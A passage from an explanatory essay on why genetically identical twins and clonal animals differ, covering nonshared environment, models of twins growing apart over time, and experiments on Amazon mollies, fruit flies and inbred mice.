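Even the small effects in the parents' rows may be inflated, because the parents described both the surroundings and the problems. A parent who finds one twin difficult may rate both as worse for that twin. Gidziela and colleagues cite an earlier study of five-year-old identical twins that used both mothers' and teachers' ratings of antisocial behaviour. Differences in how negative the mother was towards each twin correlated at 0.49 with differences in antisocial behaviour when mothers rated the behaviour, but at only 0.17 when teachers did.

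The study still had a poor chance of finding nonshared causes, because the parents described both twins' surroundings in much the same way. After allowing for genes, differences within pairs made up only 8% of the variance in the preschool scores, 23% in later childhood and 14% in adolescence. Some of that small difference probably came from careless answering, which would hide a real effect. Parents also see little of what happens between teenagers and their friends. The results cover the normal range of homes, so they can't be extended to severe neglect or abuse.

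All this research is about behaviour problems, personality and ability. Values might be easier to trace to particular experiences, since a person can often say who brought them into a church or a political party. But people are good at inventing reasons for what they believe, so these accounts are weak evidence until someone compares twins who had the experience with their co-twins who didn't.

### Are the causes random?

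Plomin now takes seriously the "gloomy prospect", the view that nonshared influences can change a person for years but nobody can predict them. These influences could come from noise in the body's own processes, or in how each person's brain interprets experiences, rather than from events themselves.

Dramatic events don't seem to be the main reason identical twins differ. Plomin describes a study by Kendler and Halberstadt, who interviewed identical twins of whom only one had suffered from major depression. They expected to hear about single events that had sent the twins in different directions, but only one pair blamed such an event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence. *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics* (Plomin and Vassos, 2025), an editorial for psychiatrists, says that the search for the influences that make twins differ has "largely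 come up empty-handed" and that, if these influences are random, life experiences depend more on chance than on choice.

Plomin and Kawakami (2025), in *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development*, extend the argument to intelligence and other cognitive abilities. The shared environment accounts for 20% to 30% of the variance in childhood, but almost none by early adulthood. In a manuscript version of the article, they attribute about 50% of the variance in adults to genes and at most 10% to short-term measurement error, which leaves about 40%. They propose that random processes inside the body and brain produce this remainder.

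The evidence for this extension is thin. Plomin and Kawakami acknowledge that nobody has yet used twins to look for the nonshared causes of adults' cognitive abilities, so they rely on failed searches for the causes of other traits. They also point out that nonshared influences on ability mostly don't last from one age to the next. That doesn't fit well with noise in the brain's initial wiring, which should leave a permanent difference. Noise that continues throughout life, such as fluctuations in attention and mood, fits better, but ordinary events whose effects wear off, like two years in a demanding job, would fit equally well.

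### Many small causes would look the same

Researchers could also fail to find large causes because the differences come from a great many small ones. If 1,000 unrelated events contributed equally to the differences within identical pairs, each would explain 0.1% of the variance in those differences, a correlation of about 0.03. A researcher would need nearly 8,000 identical pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a given event's effect, and more after allowing for the number of events tested. Measuring 20 of the events perfectly would explain 2% of the variance, about as much as the best searches have explained, even though nothing in this example is random.

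Genetics went through a similar period in the 1990s, when researchers tested a handful of genes they expected to have large effects and the results mostly failed to replicate. Much larger studies then showed that thousands of DNA differences each have a tiny effect. Scores that add up these effects now predict about 8% of the variance in liability to schizophrenia, according to Plomin and Vassos. In 2000 Turkheimer had expected the gloomy prospect to hold for genes too, with small associations that would neither replicate nor build into a coherent theory. Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, argues that the large genetic studies have proved this prediction wrong.

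Small environmental causes would be harder to find than small genetic ones. Geneticists can search a DNA sequence from end to end, but there is no complete list of the things that can happen to a person. The effects of genes also mostly add up, whereas the effect of an event may depend on everything that came before it. Turkheimer thinks development works this way. A harsh teacher might make one child defiant and another timid, and either child might have reacted differently a year earlier. Each event then affects each child, but its average effect across children is close to zero. Studying more children would not help much, because there would be no general rule to find.

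Some researchers hope to use phones, wearable devices and online records to capture thousands of small experiences as they happen. Gidziela and colleagues argue against accepting the gloomy prospect until such methods have been properly tried. Plomin co-wrote that paper, so the disagreement is more about how long to keep looking than about what the evidence has shown so far. The searches make it unlikely that a few common influences, of the kind parents can report, explain most of the differences in behaviour problems. They don't show whether the differences come from many small causes or from pure noise. Plomin uses "random" to mean unpredictable, which covers both, because an influence may be unpredictable only to someone who hasn't measured it.

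### Is the remainder free will?

Most of the remainder is unexplained, and in a 2011 article Turkheimer attributed it to choice, writing that "the nonshared environment, in a phrase, is free will". He reasoned that genes and upbringing limit what a person can become, so the variation left over measures how much control people have. Ranking traits by their nonshared share would then support the common intuition that people are more responsible for a life of crime than for being short. In *The Genetic Lottery* (2021), the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden more cautiously treats the nonshared share as an upper limit on control, since developmental noise can make twins differ without either of them choosing anything.

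Morris calls this approach "free-will-by-subtraction" and thinks it is confused, because scientists' failure to identify an influence doesn't give a person control over it. The nonshared environment's share of the variance also depends on the population, which is the reason Turkheimer gives for not using heritability to measure how much control people lack. The ranking would also have the strange result of making people more responsible for their sexual orientation than for their crimes.

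Replacing a good questionnaire with a less reliable one raises e² without making anyone freer. Turkheimer subtracts measurement error and the effects of measured differences in surroundings, but no one knows how to subtract chance in brain development, which may be most of what is left. Identical twins show that the same genes and the same home can lead to different lives. That doesn't mean the twins chose the difference, and e² doesn't measure how much of it they chose.

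### Which differences could someone foresee?

Knowing why twins diverge helps with prediction, even where it has no bearing on responsibility. When identifiable experiences make twins differ, someone who knows what those experiences will be can predict who will change and in which direction. In the extreme case of Jack and Oskar, anyone who knew in 1933 that Oskar would grow up in Nazi Germany and Jack in Trinidad could have made a good guess at their loyalties as young men. Keeping the brothers together could also have prevented the difference.

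If random noise in the wiring of the brain leaves one twin more drawn to tradition, no record of the twins' lives will reveal in advance which twin it will be, and treating the two identically won't prevent the difference. We can predict only the typical size of such differences. The correlation between identical twins lets us estimate how far apart pairs will be on average, whatever the reason.

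Many small causes of difference between twins would be predictable in principle, but someone would have to record nearly everything that happened to each twin and know what effect it had, which no parent could do. An AI developer can at least do the recording, by saving every text a copy reads and every example used in its further training. The developer might therefore be able to trace some differences between copies that would look random in twins, but would still have to work out which texts mattered.

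Noise can also lead twins to different experiences, which then widen the differences between them. *Twin Differentiation of Cognitive Ability Through Phenotype to Environment Transmission* tested this using the IQ scores of 566 pairs of twins in Louisville, Kentucky. A model in which children's abilities shape their later surroundings fitted the scores better than one in which genetic influences carry over from age to age. Suppose that one identical twin happens to read slightly better at six, chooses more books, and is well ahead by twelve. The books are a cause of the gap, and a parent who saw the pattern early could narrow it by reading more with the other twin, though nobody could have predicted at birth which twin would need the help.

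## How quickly do identical twins grow apart?

Identical twins differ about 60% to 75% as much as strangers do in most of their values, once researchers correct for unreliable questionnaires. This figure describes twins at one time, so we can't tell from it whether the gap opened by the age of five and then stayed the same, or was still widening in old age. To find out, researchers have to test the same twins repeatedly or compare twins of different ages.

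People's values shift over time, whether or not they are twins. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2025) gave 465 high-school students a questionnaire on 19 values four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Over the three years, the students' scores correlated with their own earlier scores at between 0.30, for independence of action, and 0.56, for obeying rules. Identical twins who answer similar questionnaires at the same time mostly correlate at about 0.2 to 0.5. By this measure, teenagers' values differ from their own three years earlier nearly as much as identical twins' values differ from each other, though careless answers make both differences look larger.

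### Two models of a widening gap

Suppose that chance events push each twin's score up or down a little every year, independently of the other twin, and that one year's pushes have variance σ². If nothing undoes these pushes, they accumulate in what statisticians call a random walk. After t years, each twin's drift has variance σ²t, and the gap between the twins has variance 2σ²t. The typical gap has no upper limit, but it grows with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to double.

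In the other model, something pulls each twin back towards a shared set point, such as a level of sociability that suits their genes. The further a twin has strayed, the stronger the pull, and k is the rate at which a deviation fades, as a fraction of its size per year. The variance of the gap is (σ²/k)(1 − e^(−2kt)). At first it grows almost exactly as in the random walk, because the pull is weak while the twins are still close to their set point. Later, the pull balances the new pushes and the variance settles at σ²/k.

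If k is 0.1 a year, 2kt equals 1 after five years. By then the gap has reached 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of its final variance and about 80% of its final width.

| Years after starting out the same | Variance of the gap, random walk | Variance of the gap, pull-back with k = 0.1 | Width of the pull-back gap, as a share of its final width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ² | 1.8σ² | 43% |
| 5 | 10σ² | 6.3σ² | 80% |
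| 10 | 20σ² | 8.6σ² | 93% |
| 20 | 40σ² | 9.8σ² | 99% |
| 50 | 100σ² | 10σ² | 100% |

These are years of human life, which don't convert in any obvious way into an AI's running time.

Researchers could not tell the models apart in a study lasting a year or two. Over longer periods, they can check whether the variance within pairs keeps growing and whether the same pairs stay far apart. In a random walk every push is permanent, so the average gap can stop widening only if the pushes stop, and each pair's gap then stays fixed. In the pull-back model, old differences fade while new ones form, so the average gap can hold steady while individual pairs move closer together or further apart. Once the average gap has levelled off, the correlation between a pair's gap today and its gap s years later is e^(−ks). If k is 0.1, the correlation is 0.57 after 5.6 years.

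### Personality from infancy to old age

Research on personality covers the widest range of ages. *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014) combined 24 studies that had tested twins or other siblings at least twice, covering 21,057 pairs aged 1 to 86.

Near birth, genes accounted for nearly 70% of the variance in personality and the nonshared environment for about 30%. By age 15 the split was roughly even. Over those 15 years, the gap between identical twins therefore widened from about 57% to 72% of the gap between strangers. It took another 45 years to reach a little under 80%. After correction for measurement error, the nonshared environment's share of the variance rose from about 20% in early childhood to about 37% at age 30 and then stayed flat. If twins had instead drifted apart in a random walk from birth, the nonshared variance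 would have doubled between 30 and 60, raising its share from 37% to about 54%.

Some of the early widening may only reflect a change in who describes the twins, since parents usually describe the personalities of small children, while teenagers and adults describe their own. When Briley and Tucker-Drob used only self-reports, which begin at age nine, the fall in heritability was too small to distinguish from no change.

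They also estimated how long each kind of influence lasts. The correlation between genetic influences at one test and those 5.6 years later was about 0.55 in infancy and rose to nearly 1 by age 30. Different genetic influences evidently matter at different stages of childhood, but this doesn't make identical twins grow apart, because both go through the same changes. The table shows how well nonshared influences persisted, after correction for measurement error. The last two columns are calculated from the two models, with the random walk starting at birth.

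| Age at first test | Correlation of nonshared influences over 5.6 years | Correlation in a random walk | k that would give the observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 45 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The observed correlations are well below what a random walk would produce, especially in young people. Briley and Tucker-Drob treat their corrected figures as upper bounds because the usual measure of reliability can exaggerate error. If the true correlations are lower, they fit a random walk even less well. Twins in their thirties stay about as far apart on average as before, but many of the differences within pairs fade and new ones replace them.

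A pull-back model with a single value of k doesn't fit either, because the correlation would be the same at 60 as at 30. The reason may be that people settle down. Someone who keeps the same job, spouse and friends for 20 years meets fewer new influences and has less reason to shed the effects of old ones. Or each twin may have a slightly different set point, perhaps because their brains developed differently, so part of the gap never fades. Two tests a few years apart can't distinguish between these explanations.

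A later study, *Kids Becoming Less Alike* (Mõttus, Briley and colleagues, 2019), avoided the problem of changing questionnaires by using one set of questions for more than 2,500 twins, triplets and quadruplets in Texas, most aged 8 to 18. Both the children and their parents rated the children on five broad traits. Between ages 8 and 18, the variance in parents' ratings grew by 21% to 46%, depending on the trait. In the children's own ratings, the variance grew by 17% to 74% for four of the traits and hardly changed for openness to experience.

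The "kids" in the title are children in general, not identical twins. Most of the growth in variance was genetic. Averaged over the five traits, the study's estimates imply that nonshared variance fell by about 10% in the children's ratings and rose by about 5% in the parents'. A random walk from birth would have more than doubled it. The most extreme case was children's own ratings of extraversion, where the estimated gap between identical twins went from about 92% of the gap between strangers at age 8 to 66% at 18, mainly because strangers had moved apart.

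Only 358 of the children took part more than once, so the results mostly compare different children of different ages. They also conflict with the fall in heritability that Briley and Tucker-Drob found in childhood. Mõttus and colleagues suspect that the fall came from changes in the kind of questionnaire and the switch from parents' ratings to self-reports. They point out that another meta-analysis, which relied mostly on self-reports from age nine, found heritability rising at these ages. Neither set of results seems to show nonshared differences accumulating year after year.

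### Religious and political values

Religion is a good test because many people reconsider their parents' faith when they leave home. *Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood* (Koenig, McGue and Iacono, 2008) followed two groups of female twins from Minnesota, one tested at about 14 and 18 and the other at about 20 and 25. The twins answered nine questions, such as how often they prayed and how important religion was in their daily lives. At each age there were 138 to 164 complete identical pairs and 80 to 93 complete fraternal pairs.

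| Age | Correlation, identical | Gap, identical | Correlation, fraternal | Gap, fraternal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.76 | 49% |
| 18 | 0.78 | 47% | 0.69 | 56% |
| 20 | 0.76 | 49% | 0.59 | 64% |
| 25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.39 | 78% |

At 14, fraternal twins were as alike in religiousness as identical twins. By 25, fraternal twins differed 78% as much as strangers, while identical twins were no further apart than the 14-year-old twins. Both kinds of twins were growing up and leaving home over these years, so that alone doesn't seem to drive identical twins apart. A woman's religiousness at 25 correlated at 0.81 with her own at 20, and at 0.75 with her identical twin's at 20.

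The steady correlation for identical twins is weaker evidence against a random walk than it looks. Koenig and colleagues attributed 24% of the variance to nonshared influences at every age. But the questionnaire's reliability was 0.84 to 0.88, so 12 to 16 of those 24 points may be measurement error. That leaves about 8 points at age 14 and 12 at age 25, which is too small a remainder, with so few pairs, to tell whether it was constant or growing in proportion to age.

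How long the differences lasted is more informative. The nonshared parts of the women's scores correlated at 0.29 between ages 14 and 18 and at 0.33 between ages 20 and 25. Error also lowers these correlations. For the older group, about 8 points of variance carried over (0.33 × 24), out of roughly 11.5 that were not error, so the true correlation is about 0.7. The younger group's is nearly the same. A correlation of 0.7 over about four years corresponds to a k of about 0.1 a year, whereas a random walk would give a correlation of about 0.9. This favours the pull-back model but doesn't rule out the random walk, because the margins of error include 0.9.

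The longest study of political attitudes surveyed 2,471 twins three times over ten years. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*, Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues (2024) found that genes and environment both helped keep views stable, but only the environment explained why views changed. On social issues, only the environment that twins shared was important for change, so twins tended to shift together. On economic issues, experiences that the twins did not share also mattered. In remarks quoted in PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, the researchers suggest socialization and peer groups as the kind of shared influence that changes social views.

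Older studies disagree about what causes change. Koenig and colleagues cite two studies of traditionalism, one following twins from 17 to 25 and the other from 20 to 30, which both attributed change mainly to the nonshared environment. Whatever the cause, the gap between twins may not widen. It stays the same if they shift together, and if they shift separately it may either widen or stay the same on average, as it does in the pull-back model once new differences appear no faster than old ones fade.

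Differences in social views can last for a few years. In *Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations*, Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues followed Danish and American twins for three to four years. In both countries, individual experiences as well as genes helped keep social views stable, so twins who disagreed tended to keep disagreeing. The shared environment mattered for social views only among the Danes, who were younger. Genes contributed to stable economic views only among the Americans, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Rasmussen and colleagues that genes help stabilise both kinds of views. Results from one country and age group may not hold in another.

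Authoritarianism shows a pattern closer to the reverse of drift. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) compared 1,198 complete pairs of German twins, 583 of them identical, aged about 15, 21 and 27. Twins were less alike at 15 than as adults in both authoritarianism and social dominance orientation. They were most alike in authoritarianism at 27 and in social dominance orientation at 21.

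The researchers had expected genetic differences to become more important with age, but found no significant change. For authoritarianism, the surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings had a negligible effect at 15 and a substantial one in the adults. Kandler and colleagues think that twins may talk about politics more once they can vote, or may have the same friends. If so, the twins are making each other more alike, which would not happen in pairs who never met.

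This was a single survey, run between 2018 and 2020, so the 27-year-olds differ from the 15-year-olds in when they grew up as well as in age. It also measured each attitude with only four statements, with reliabilities of 0.59 for authoritarianism and 0.50 for social dominance. Correcting for measurement error reduced the nonshared share, across all ages, to 14% for authoritarianism and 37% for social dominance. Identical twins would then differ about 37% as much as strangers do in authoritarianism and about 61% as much in social dominance.

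The levelling-off model fits better than the random walk. The evidence is strong for personality, where the data extend into old age and the random walk wrongly predicts both the size of the gap and how long differences last. The evidence is more tentative for values, because most of the studies follow people for only a few years in their teens and twenties. Still, the Israeli seven-year-olds already differed from their identical twins 73% to 90% as much as from strangers, a range similar to that for adults. If k is near 0.1 for values generally, most of the eventual gap opens within about ten years, and a difference between two twins halves in about seven.

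### How twins can stay alike when apart

The pull-back model requires a cause for the pull. One candidate is the way people choose their surroundings. The cause can't be a shared family for twins in different homes, or conversation for twins who have never met.

Behavioural geneticists distinguish three ways in which people's genes and surroundings come to match. Parents who love books may pass on their genes and also fill the house with books. A cheerful child gets friendlier treatment from teachers. And a child who likes company seeks out other children. The second and third still apply to twins raised by different families, but the first does not. Sociable twins in different towns may each join teams, make many friends and find work that involves talking to people, without knowing what the other has done.

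Briley and Tucker-Drob describe an argument that the surroundings people choose might matter more than chance events. A lucky meeting happens once, while a sociable person looks for company every week, so the effects of company build up. Choosing surroundings can also undo the effects of chance. A twin who takes a solitary job may become quieter, but if solitude doesn't suit her, she may leave for a busier office and become more talkative again, and so more like her sister. The same could happen with values. Kandler and colleagues give the example of young adults who lean conservative and choose news sources and friends that confirm their views.

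Twins' choices narrow the gap between them only if those choices follow the disposition they share. Teachers and employers respond to how hard-working someone is, whatever the reason, and people may likewise choose on the basis of what they have become. A twin who has grown quieter by chance might then prefer quiet places and become quieter still. If choices worked mostly in this way, genetic and nonshared variance would grow by the same proportion. Genetic variance grew more for most of the ratings that Mõttus and colleagues examined, but proportional growth fitted the data best for parents' ratings of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion.

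Religiousness also fits the idea that people follow their dispositions once they have more choice. Its estimated heritability rose from 2% at age 14 to 46% at age 25, as the shared environment became less important. Authoritarianism did not show this pattern in the German study, though a larger sample or longer questionnaires might have revealed it.

None of this proves that choosing surroundings is the cause. Genes might influence personality more directly, as they do height. A child with a late growth spurt falls behind and then catches up without choosing anything. Either process would move identical twins towards a common set point. The two would differ when choice is limited, because twins can choose similar surroundings only if these are available to both. Oskar, who grew up in Nazi Germany, could not have chosen Jack's Jewish upbringing, for example.

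## Do genetically identical animals behave alike?

Human twins never live in exactly the same surroundings, so twin studies can't show how much they would still differ in identical ones. Experiments on clonal animals can match surroundings much more closely. Researchers can raise dozens of clones, give each one the same tank, food and temperature from birth, and record nearly everything it does. They can also change one condition, such as whether the animals have company, and see whether the clones become more or less alike.

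The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, is unusually well suited to studying whether genetically identical animals behave alike. All Amazon mollies are female, and a mother's young are genetic copies of her. Her eggs need sperm from a related species to start developing, but the offspring don't inherit the male's DNA. The young need no care from their mother, so experimenters can separate them on the day of birth. The species began as a cross between two others, so it also avoids the harmful effects of inbreeding that can complicate research on laboratory strains.

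### Fish that grew up alone

In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) expected clones raised alone in matching tanks to behave alike. They took 12 newborn fish from each of eight broods born to sister mothers and divided each brood among three treatments. Some fish lived alone from birth, behind a sponge wall that let water and smells through but hid the neighbouring fish. Others lived in groups of four for 7 or 28 days before the researchers separated them. All had plenty of food, and the temperature varied by no more than 1 °C.

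At seven weeks old, each fish went into a bare round tank, where a camera recorded how far it swam in five minutes. The researchers repeated the test every other day until each of the 94 surviving fish had four scores. With several scores per fish, they could separate lasting differences between fish from the ups and downs of each one. Biologists summarise the result as *repeatability*:

- repeatability = variance between individuals ÷ (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

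For the fish that had always lived alone, the variance was 19.4 between individuals and 39.4 within them, so repeatability was about 19.4 ÷ (19.4 + 39.4) = 0.33. Bierbach and colleagues report 0.35 because their statistical model estimates the ratio directly.

| Time spent with other fish | Variance between individuals | Variance within individuals | Repeatability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
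| None | 19.4 | 39.4 | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| 7 days | 18.0 | 30.9 | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.57 |
| 28 days | 11.4 | 26.2 | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.51 |

High repeatability among clones means that they differ consistently from one another, whereas a high twin correlation means that twins are alike. Repeatability is the correlation between one animal's scores on two occasions. At a repeatability of 0.35, a fish's scores on two days differ about 81% as much as the scores of two different fish. Each fish had its own typical level of activity, but its activity varied a lot from day to day.

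So the clones behaved differently from one another even when isolated from birth, and having company didn't increase those differences. The second result is less certain, because the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

After commenters on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, alerted them to a problem, the researchers found a mistake in the data that Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2018) had posted online. They had joined a table of body sizes to a table of behaviour that listed the fish in a different order, so many fish got another fish's size. They replaced the files in February 2026, and that May they reported in an *Author Correction* (2026) that the main findings still held in a new analysis. One detail changed: smaller fish were slightly more active than larger ones, whereas the original analysis had found no effect of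 size.

The experiment rules out genes, living with other fish, and any large difference between the tanks as the main cause of the fish's individuality. It can't distinguish random variation in the fish's development from tiny differences in their surroundings, such as where food drifted or which smells came through the sponge.

### Differences on the first day of life

The differences between clones don't seem to come only from events after birth. For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 Amazon mollies every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for their first ten weeks. The fish already differed on the first day, when their hourly swimming speeds had a repeatability of 0.65. Those that were faster in the first week also tended to be faster in the tenth.

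The 0.65 isn't directly comparable with the 0.35 from the earlier experiment. Each hourly score summarises 1,200 photographs, which smooths out brief changes in speed, and a fish stressed by the move to its new tank might have stayed agitated all day. But a day's agitation wouldn't easily explain why differences lasted ten weeks. Laskowski and colleagues suggest that the causes include chance in development before birth, chemical tags on DNA, and differences in the hormones or nutrients that mothers supply. They acknowledge that events in the few hours between birth and the move might also have contributed.

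A larger experiment suggests that mothers matter a lot, at least for swimming speed. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 Amazon mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks. The mother's identity explained 66% of the variance in swimming speed, and lasting differences between individuals with the same mother explained only 6%. Two fish with the same mother would then differ in typical speed about 29% as much as two fish with different mothers. For the time a fish spent near its refuge, the mother's identity explained 2% of the variance and individual differences explained 27%.

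All 13 mothers came from the same clonal line and had lived in similar conditions, and a mother's own speed didn't predict her offspring's. So the fast and slow families probably differed because of something like nutrition or hormones in the mother's body, a part of the environment the researchers couldn't standardise. With only 13 mothers, the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 37% to 89%.

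These results make the earlier evidence of individuality at birth look weaker. Once Gallagher and colleagues allowed for differences between mothers, the repeatability of swimming speed stayed below 0.2 for the first three weeks, compared with more than 0.4 in the 2022 experiment by Laskowski and colleagues. The 2022 team had checked for an effect of the mother and found none, but with 26 fish from eight mothers they could easily have missed one. They may have counted some differences between families as differences between individuals.

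About half of Gallagher's fish lived in water that also flowed through the tank of a predatory cichlid, which the researchers fed an anaesthetised molly twice a week. These fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to their refuges, but differed from each other as much as the fish in safe water did. Gallagher and colleagues take this as evidence that individuality begins before birth. It could also mean that a threat facing every fish equally shifts them all in the same direction, regardless of when their differences arose.

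Mothers can also make genetically identical animals differ after birth. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that, among inbred mice, differences in maternal care were correlated with differences in the pups' behaviour. The paper suggests that pups whose mothers spent less time in the nest may have explored more and so had more varied experiences. Because the evidence is correlational, the pups' behaviour may also have affected how their mothers cared for them.

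### Random wiring in fruit flies

The clearest evidence for developmental noise comes from fruit flies. A fly placed on a platform surrounded by water, with a black stripe out of reach on either side, walks back and forth between the stripes. Some flies keep to a narrow path and others wander widely. In one set of experiments, these differences persisted over several days, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 between tests.

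Genes seemed to explain little of this variation. The researchers bred from the three pairs of flies with the narrowest paths and the three pairs with the widest, and found no difference between the two sets of offspring. Three pairs per group are too few to rule out a small genetic effect, but a large one should have shown up. Highly inbred flies also varied as much as ordinary ones.

The difference instead depended on a group of nerve cells that connect the two sides of the fly's visual system. As the brain develops, a partly random process determines which of two places each cell sends its main fibre to. *Family-based selection* recounts that the resulting left-right asymmetry predicts how well a fly orients itself towards objects. In 103 flies, those with more asymmetric wiring tended to wander less from a narrow path (a correlation of −0.67), and asymmetry statistically accounted for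 about 45% of the variance in this behaviour.

Two further experiments suggest that the wiring caused the difference in behaviour. When the researchers silenced these cells, the correlation between wiring and wandering disappeared. When they deprived flies of sight in one eye, making the visual input lopsided, the flies kept to narrower paths. The researchers had chosen 20 flies with wide paths for this test, and some of those would have taken narrower paths on a second attempt by chance, but the average path also narrowed across all 79 flies they treated.

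The flies' wiring doesn't change in adulthood, so their walking habits can't have caused the differences in it. Noise in development left each fly with slightly different wiring, which affected how it behaved. Researchers have not shown anything like this for the differences between human twins. Plomin attributes those differences to random influences largely because searches for other causes have failed.

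### Feedback that enlarges early differences

Noise and small differences in surroundings can make two clones differ slightly, and feedback can then enlarge the difference. For example, a clone that wins a fight and gets more food may grow larger and win the next fight too.

Feedback makes differences between animals grow, whereas a pull towards a shared set point seems to limit how far human twins grow apart. Suppose the chance pushes have variance σ² a week, as in the pull-back model, but any deviation grows by a fraction g of its size each week instead of fading. After t weeks, the gap between two animals that started out the same has variance (σ²/g)(e^(2gt) − 1). If g is 0.1, this is about 64σ² after ten weeks, compared with 20σ² in a random walk and 8.6σ² with a pull-back of the same strength.

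The swimming speeds of Laskowski's fish diverged over ten weeks, which she and her colleagues interpret as a sign of feedback. For example, an active fish might find more food and so become more active. But speeds would also diverge in a random walk, and body size and growth explained less than 1% of the variation in speed, which makes a loop through food and growth unlikely. A better test is whether early differences predict later changes. With feedback, a fish that starts out slightly faster should tend to pull further ahead, while in a random walk it is as likely to slow down as to speed up.

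In a version of this test, Freund and colleagues (2013, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*) put 40 young female inbred mice in one large enclosure for three months. The mice were nearly identical genetically, with perhaps 8 to 12 single-letter differences across the genome from new mutations. Each carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers measured exploration by *roaming entropy*, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of time a mouse spends near each antenna. It is zero for a mouse that stays in one place and highest for one that spreads its time evenly across the enclosure.

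Freund and colleagues divided the three months into four periods and reported that the variance between mice in their running totals of roaming entropy rose 22-fold from the first period to the last. The variance of a running total would grow even if the mice never became more different from each other. If every mouse had kept exactly the same score in each period, each total would have quadrupled and the variance would have grown 16-fold. The remaining growth, from 16-fold to 22-fold, means that the typical gap between mice in their average scores over the whole experiment was only about 17% wider than in the first period.

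The mice did diverge, but probably not through simple feedback. How much a mouse roamed in the first period didn't reliably predict how much its roaming changed later, and Freund and colleagues write that new differences "completely wiped out" the original ones. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, a follow-up with 38 mice, used average scores for each period instead of a running total and again found growing differences. Some mice kept exploring widely, while others explored less as they got used to the enclosure.

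Mice that had roamed more widely also had more new nerve cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory (correlation 0.46). Exploring may stimulate the growth of new cells, and these may in turn affect how a mouse explores. However, *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* leaves open how far the new cells contribute to individuality.

*Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher et al., 2018) compared 40 mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard cages. Enrichment increased the differences between mice in some traits but not all. Because all 40 enriched mice shared one enclosure, each mouse was part of the others' surroundings, and another group might have developed differently.

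The best evidence for feedback comes from mice that could compete for resources. Zipple, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive social feedback amplifies the role of early life contingency*, released about 100 genetically identical young mice into outdoor enclosures where all could reach the same kinds of food and shelter. In this strain, only males fight over territory. Over 46 days, some males gained control of resources and shut others out, while the females stayed similar to each other. According to *Survival of the luckiest?* (2025), an NPR story republished by WHCP, the successful males met about five times as many females as the unsuccessful ones.

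Michael Sheehan, one of the researchers, told NPR that females also have good and bad days, but that these "don't rack up over time in quite the same way". The comparison is persuasive because both sexes lived in the same enclosures. It isn't a perfect test of competition, since males and females also differ in their hormones and in other ways. The researchers also don't know which early events led the males to develop differently.

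Limited competition for food may also explain why being kept with other fish made no clear difference to Bierbach's fish. They had as much food as they could eat, partly to prevent competition from making some grow larger than others. A fish that dominated its tankmates therefore gained little, and an early advantage had less chance to grow.

Even without feedback, a small but steady difference in behaviour can add up to a large difference in outcomes. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, followed 34 Amazon mollies for 280 days and counted 2,522 offspring in 152 broods. Some fish consistently had larger offspring than others (a repeatability of 0.40) or larger broods (0.18). If a fish has a few more young in every brood, its lead in total offspring grows with each brood, even if the difference per brood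 stays the same. Fish that spent more time feeding in their first four weeks grew larger, and larger fish had larger young.

Scherer and colleagues also corrected their paper, disclosing in a 2026 *Author Correction* that they had put the fish through nine extra days of behavioural tests between the feeding observations and breeding. Every fish had the same tests, so the tests are unlikely to explain why the fish differed.

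### Are clones as different as unrelated animals?

The molly experiments show that clones differ, but repeatability doesn't show whether they differ less than animals with different genes would. Repeatability is the share of the variation in a behavior that comes from consistent differences between individuals. *Repeatability and Predictability of Calf Feeding Behaviors* cites an average of 0.37 from 759 estimates across many species, close to the 0.35 for mollies raised alone. The two figures could be close even if genes matter, because clones in matching tanks might differ less from each other than wild animals do but also vary less from day to day.

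Comparing the variance between individuals directly is more informative. Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026) found in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality* that this variance was about three times greater in ordinary crickets than in highly inbred ones. The typical gap between two inbred crickets would then be √(1/3), or about 58%, of the gap between two ordinary ones. This is close to the 60% to 75% estimated for most human values. The match may be a coincidence, since the crickets' behaviour has little in common with human values.

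Other comparisons suggest that genes matter less. Inbred fruit flies varied as much as ordinary ones in how they walked between the stripes, and Bierbach and colleagues say that their clones varied about as much as Atlantic mollies, a related species that reproduces sexually. The fish comparison is weaker because it used a separate experiment on another species. Removing genetic differences probably affects some behaviours more than others, just as the mother in Gallagher's fish had a large effect on speed but a small one on refuge use.

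Twin researchers have long known that identical twins differ for reasons other than genes and a shared home, and the cricket results suggest that genes can still account for most of the lasting differences between individuals. The Leibniz Association's *Clonal fish may spawn differently* (2023), a news item about Scherer's experiment, therefore goes too far in claiming that "the paradigm of twin-research is currently crumbling".

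### Activity and exploration are not values

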